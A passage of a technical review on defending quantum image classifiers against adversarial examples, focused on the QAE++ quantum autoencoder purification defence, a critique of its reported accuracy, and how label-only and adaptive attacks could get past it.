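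A service can hinder this averaging by storing each answer and returning it whenever the same input is repeated. The attacker would then have to vary the input slightly each time, producing the run of near-identical queries that stateful detectors are designed to flag. Shot noise may therefore be more useful with a detector than alone, much as random cropping helped the classical detector. No study appears to have tested that combination on a quantum classifier.

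A classical service could give equally noisy answers. If its model assigns class A a probability of 55%, it can return "A" at random 55% of the time, or take the majority of 37 such draws. A customer who sees only the answers couldn't distinguish this from a quantum circuit with m = 0.1, and HopSkipJump would need just as many queries. The classical service would also avoid repeated shots, because an ordinary computer calculates the probability once and then draws random answers with almost no further computation. Unlike this classical noise, quantum measurement noise remains even for someone who knows the model, but only as long as that person can't simulate the circuit.

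## Cleaning inputs with a quantum autoencoder

The owner of a classifier can also clean each input before classifying it, a defence known as purification. Noisy answers and query detectors make an attacker's search harder but don't change the input. *Defending Quantum Classifiers against Adversarial Perturbations through Quantum Autoencoders* (Andrews, Sanjaya and Mishra, 2026) introduces QAE++, a system that compresses each image with a quantum circuit, rebuilds it, and gives no answer if the result looks suspicious.

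The quantum autoencoder is meant as an alternative to adversarial training. It learns from clean images only, whereas adversarial training needs adversarial examples in advance. A classifier's owner may be unable to run attacks on it to produce those examples, or may want one defence for several classifiers. Training on one attack can also fail to protect against others, as it did for the networks trained on FGSM.

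### Compressing and rebuilding a state

Romero, Olson and Aspuru-Guzik designed the circuit for quantum states, such as those of a hydrogen molecule, in *Quantum autoencoders for efficient compression of quantum data* (2016). An encoder U acts on n qubits and is trained to move all the information into k of them, leaving the other n − k "trash" qubits in |0⟩. The circuit discards the trash qubits, replaces them with fresh ones in |0⟩, and decodes by running U backwards, so only U needs training. Training maximises the encoding fidelity F, the probability that all the trash qubits would read 0 if measured.

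Suppose every clean image has four pixels, the first two equal and the last two equal. Amplitude encoding stores such an image in two qubits. A single gate on the second qubit, called the trash qubit, always turns it to |0⟩, so the first qubit can hold the whole image. If an attacker changes an image with brightnesses 3, 3, 1, 1 to 3.5, 2.5, 1, 1, the trash qubit reads 0 with a probability of 97.6%, and in that case the decoder returns the original 3, 3, 1, 1. But if the attacker changes the image to 3.5, 3.5, 1, 1, the first two pixels are still equal, so the trash qubit always reads 0 and the decoder returns the altered image.

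Khatun and Usman (2025), in *Classical Autoencoder Distillation of Quantum Adversarial Manipulations*, give the usual reason to expect that rebuilding real images with an autoencoder removes adversarial changes. Clean images occupy a small part of the space of all possible images, adversarial changes push them out of it, and the autoencoder tends to bring them back. The argument doesn't apply to adversarial examples that stay within the part the autoencoder can reproduce.

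### When the system refuses to answer

After classifying the rebuilt image, QAE++ computes a confidence value

C = F + l/2

where l is the gap between the two highest class scores. It rejects the input if C is below a threshold T. The owner sets T from 2,000 clean validation images, by adding two parts:

- the fidelity that 99% of the images exceed, minus 0.05
- half of the average gap for mislabelled images, after subtracting 0.01 from that average

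Clean MNIST images had an average fidelity of 0.975 and an average gap of 0.198, so C was about 1.07. For images attacked with FGSM at a budget of 0.30, the average fidelity fell to 0.778, the average gap to 0.051, and C to about 0.80.

Because C is a sum, a large gap can make up for low fidelity. If T were 0.9, an attacked image with a fidelity of 0.78 would pass once the gap reached 0.24, slightly more than the average for clean images. Andrews and colleagues intended this, since a confident prediction is usually right. But an attacker can aim for a confident wrong answer, as Athalye and colleagues did to get past the local intrinsic dimensionality detector.

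### Accuracy with and without the defence

Andrews and colleagues simulated ten-qubit classifiers with 100, 200 and 300 layers on all ten classes of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with images enlarged to 32 × 32 pixels. The quantum autoencoder has four layers, with 120 trainable angles in total. For comparison, they trained a classical autoencoder with 91,424 parameters, also on clean images only. The table gives the 100-layer classifier's accuracy on 8,000 test images under FGSM. Results under PGD were within five percentage points of these.

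| Data and budget | No defence | Classical autoencoder | Quantum autoencoder | QAE++ (with rejection) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | 81.2% | 81.5% | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| MNIST, 0.10 | 18.2% | 62.0% | 66.7% | 66.6% |
| MNIST, 0.20 | 0.7% | 35.4% | 44.9% | 55.4% |
| MNIST, 0.30 | 0.0% | 15.0% | 21.8% | 78.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, clean | 65.6% | 64.9% | 64.4% | 64.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.10 | 22.2% | 53.0% | 43.8% | 46.4% |
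| Fashion-MNIST, 0.20 | 0.5% | 36.4% | 19.3% | 31.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.30 | 0.0% | 17.5% | 3.2% | 33.7% |

Without rejection, the quantum autoencoder did better than the classical one on MNIST and worse on Fashion-MNIST, at every budget and depth tested. QAE++ raised very few false alarms with the 100-layer classifier, rejecting none of the 8,000 clean MNIST images and ten of the clean Fashion-MNIST images, two of which it had labelled correctly.

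The last column is misleading because it counts the rejection of a misclassified image as a correct answer. On MNIST at a budget of 0.30, the quantum autoencoder alone leads to a wrong label for 78.2% of the images. A system that rejected every image would therefore score 78.2%, slightly more than QAE++. The paper's headline gain of 68 percentage points over the classical autoencoder relies on the same scoring. On the 300-layer classifier, QAE++ scores 76.4% and the classical autoencoder scores 8.5%, but the classical autoencoder could not reject images. If it had rejected every image, it would have scored 91.5%.

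Separating the outcomes gives a clearer picture of the 100-layer classifier on MNIST.

| FGSM budget | Right label | Wrong label | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 75.3% | 24.7% | 0.0% |
| 0.10 | 65.9% | 32.6% | 1.5% |
| 0.15 | 52.6% | 37.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.20 | 30.6% | 30.3% | 39.1% |
| 0.25 | 13.9% | 15.9% | 70.3% |
| 0.30 | 6.2% | 6.3% | 87.5% |

When the attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.30, the system rarely answers, and half of its answers are wrong, so 6.3% of the images get a wrong label. But an attacker with that budget could change each pixel by only 0.15 and get a wrong label on 37.6% of the images. The worst-case share of wrong labels for a budget of 0.30 is therefore at least 37.6%. On Fashion-MNIST, the share of wrong labels peaked at 70.3%, at a budget of 0.25.

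The classical autoencoder in this comparison is also weaker than the published defence it represents. Khatun and Usman trained theirs to turn attacked images back into clean ones. They report that it raised a similar classifier's accuracy from 0% to 80% on MNIST and 65% on Fashion-MNIST at an attack budget of 0.3, counting only correct labels. The comparison retrained the autoencoder on clean images, which makes sense for an owner who has no adversarial examples, but the result doesn't show that the quantum version beats the original.

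### Attacks that ignored the autoencoder

None of the attacks on QAE++ was gradient-free, since FGSM and PGD both used the classifier's gradients. None appears to have been adaptive either, because every defence seems to have received the same altered images. *When Not to Classify* (2017) calls this case, in which the attacker knows the classifier but not the defence, "zero knowledge". Wrong labels also became less common above a budget of 0.15, which supports this reading because Athalye and colleagues say that a test may be poor if a larger budget doesn't help the attacker.

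An adaptive attack would be simple to run. The autoencoder adds eight layers to a circuit of at least 100, and a simulator can differentiate through all of them. The attacker would add a loss term that keeps C above the threshold.

This kind of attack defeated the closest classical relative of QAE++. *MagNet* (2017) also cleans images with autoencoders, rejects those that look abnormal, and trains without adversarial examples. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) assumed they didn't know the defender's autoencoders, so they trained 32 of their own. They searched for images that fooled the classifier and passed the detectors with all 32, and these images fooled the real defence 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The defence raised the average ℓ₂ change from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10,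 but stopped almost no attacks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) describes similar results for ten detectors.

Newer purifiers, which clean images with diffusion models, have done better, but their reported accuracy under attack has fallen with further testing. The best known, DiffPure, first reported 71.29% on CIFAR-10. Later tests lowered this to 51.13% and then, in *ADBM* (2024), to 45.83%. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% for a version of DiffPure under an attack that makes smooth, natural-looking changes with no fixed limit per pixel. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) concludes that such purifiers owe their robustness mainly to randomness and don't really remove the perturbation. Attacking them takes a lot of computation, and one successful attack in *Keep It Real* used two large graphics processors for two days. Attacking a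 four-layer autoencoder takes far less. Most of these attacks used gradients, so the results are a reason to distrust untested purifiers but not evidence about gradient-free attacks in particular.

### Searching the whole system with labels

An attacker who sees only the classifier's answers doesn't need to know that there is an autoencoder. Each query passes through both the cleaning step and the classifier, so the attack searches for the decision boundary of the two combined. The cleaning step can still make the attacker waste queries. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, found that a single preprocessing step, such as resizing, made label-only attacks up to seven times less effective, because many of the changes they tried had no effect after preprocessing. Attackers who knew the step could avoid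 this, and the paper also gives a way to identify the step through queries.

With the same knowledge, an attacker could benefit from a quantum autoencoder. Andrews and colleagues don't state how many qubits they kept. If they kept six, the rebuilt image depends mainly on 2⁶ = 64 directions out of 1,024. An attacker could estimate those directions from public images of digits and search only among them. Under ideal conditions, the direction HopSkipJump estimates from 100 labels has a cosine with the true direction of about 0.24 in 1,024 dimensions and 0.71 in 64.

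Rejection gives the attacker a third possible answer, which counts as a failure if the attacker wants a wrong label. This rules out some search paths. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues can start from random pixels, which QAE++ would probably reject. Starting from a real image of another digit avoids this problem, and *GuidedRay* (2026), a label-only attack, requires the attacker to have at least one. The images on the line between two clean digits also tend to pass the fidelity check. If both digits have a fidelity of 0.975 and the same ℓ₂ length, any blend of them has a fidelity of at least 0.95, because the encoder acts linearly on the amplitudes. Rejection hardly matters close to the original image, since QAE++ rejected only two of the 8,000 images attacked with a budget of 0.05.

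A rejection also gives the attacker information. The answer switches between a label and "rejected" where C equals T, which gives the attacker a second boundary. There, HopSkipJump's formula estimates the direction in which C falls fastest. Part of that direction narrows the gap between the top two classes and so leads towards a wrong label. An ordinary label-only attacker gets no such hint before reaching the class boundary. The rest of the direction only lowers the fidelity, which doesn't help the attacker, but a search restricted to the directions that the autoencoder keeps would mostly avoid that part.

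The owner can penalise users whose inputs are often rejected. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) considers services that log queries and can slow down or block a suspicious user. A search that triggers hundreds of rejections would stand out, because honest customers would trigger almost none at the rates Andrews and colleagues measured. They didn't propose using the rejection rule this way, but it may be the best argument for the rule as a defence against a query attacker.

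Rejection also has a limit. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that a system that either rejects or correctly labels every input changed by up to a distance ε can be turned into a classifier that correctly labels every input changed by up to ε/2, without rejecting any. When the system rejects an input, the new classifier searches within ε/2 of it for one that the system accepts and uses that label. The search may take far too long in practice, but the proof implies that a reliable detector is about as hard to build as a robust classifier with half the radius. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known.

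A gradient-free test of QAE++ would have been feasible. The Square Attack with 5,000 queries on each of 100 images takes 500,000 classifications, fewer than the 576,000 that Andrews and colleagues ran for each defence to cover two datasets, three depths and twelve attack settings.

### A projection that a laptop can compute

The autoencoder doesn't hide gradients, and part of its protection wouldn't depend on how the attacker searches. No physical process can increase the trace distance between two states, so the rebuilt versions of a clean and an attacked image are never further apart than the originals. A neural network has no such guarantee, and APE-GAN, another purifier that Carlini and Wagner broke, returned images that were on average further from the clean ones than the adversarial examples had been (5.8 compared with 4.3). The quantum guarantee doesn't ensure that the rebuilt states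 will be any closer together than the originals, though, and a change within the directions the autoencoder keeps may not shrink at all.

A classical program can provide the same guarantee. Cao and Wang (2020), in *Noise-Assisted Quantum Autoencoder*, show that a fully trained quantum autoencoder keeps the leading eigenvectors of the data's density matrix. For amplitude-encoded images, each image is scaled to length 1, and the matrix contains the average product of each pair of pixels. PCA finds the eigenvectors of nearly the same matrix, but subtracts the average image first. *Learning Disentangled Representations with Quantum Variational Autoencoders* (2026) adds that entanglement lets the quantum version capture nonlinear relationships. That claim is doubtful for this circuit, because entangling gates also act linearly on the amplitudes. Whenever the trash qubits read 0, the output is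 the input's projection onto the space spanned by the kept eigenvectors, and F is the share of the image's squared length in that space. For 1,024 pixels, a laptop can calculate both the projection and F.

A classical projection followed by the same rejection rule would therefore be the natural comparison, but the paper doesn't include it. The small number of trainable angles is not much of an advantage either, because QAE++ measures the rebuilt state to recover an image and then re-encodes that image for the classifier. On hardware, reading out 1,024 pixels with 10,000 shots could leave an error of up to about 16% of the image vector's norm.

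A quantum autoencoder is easier to justify when the data are quantum states that no classical computer can store, the use Romero and colleagues had in mind. It could clean states that an attacker had altered in transit, without anyone having to measure and describe them first. But it would rely on regularities already in the data, which an attacker could also learn, whereas an error-correcting code adds redundancy that the owner can keep secret.
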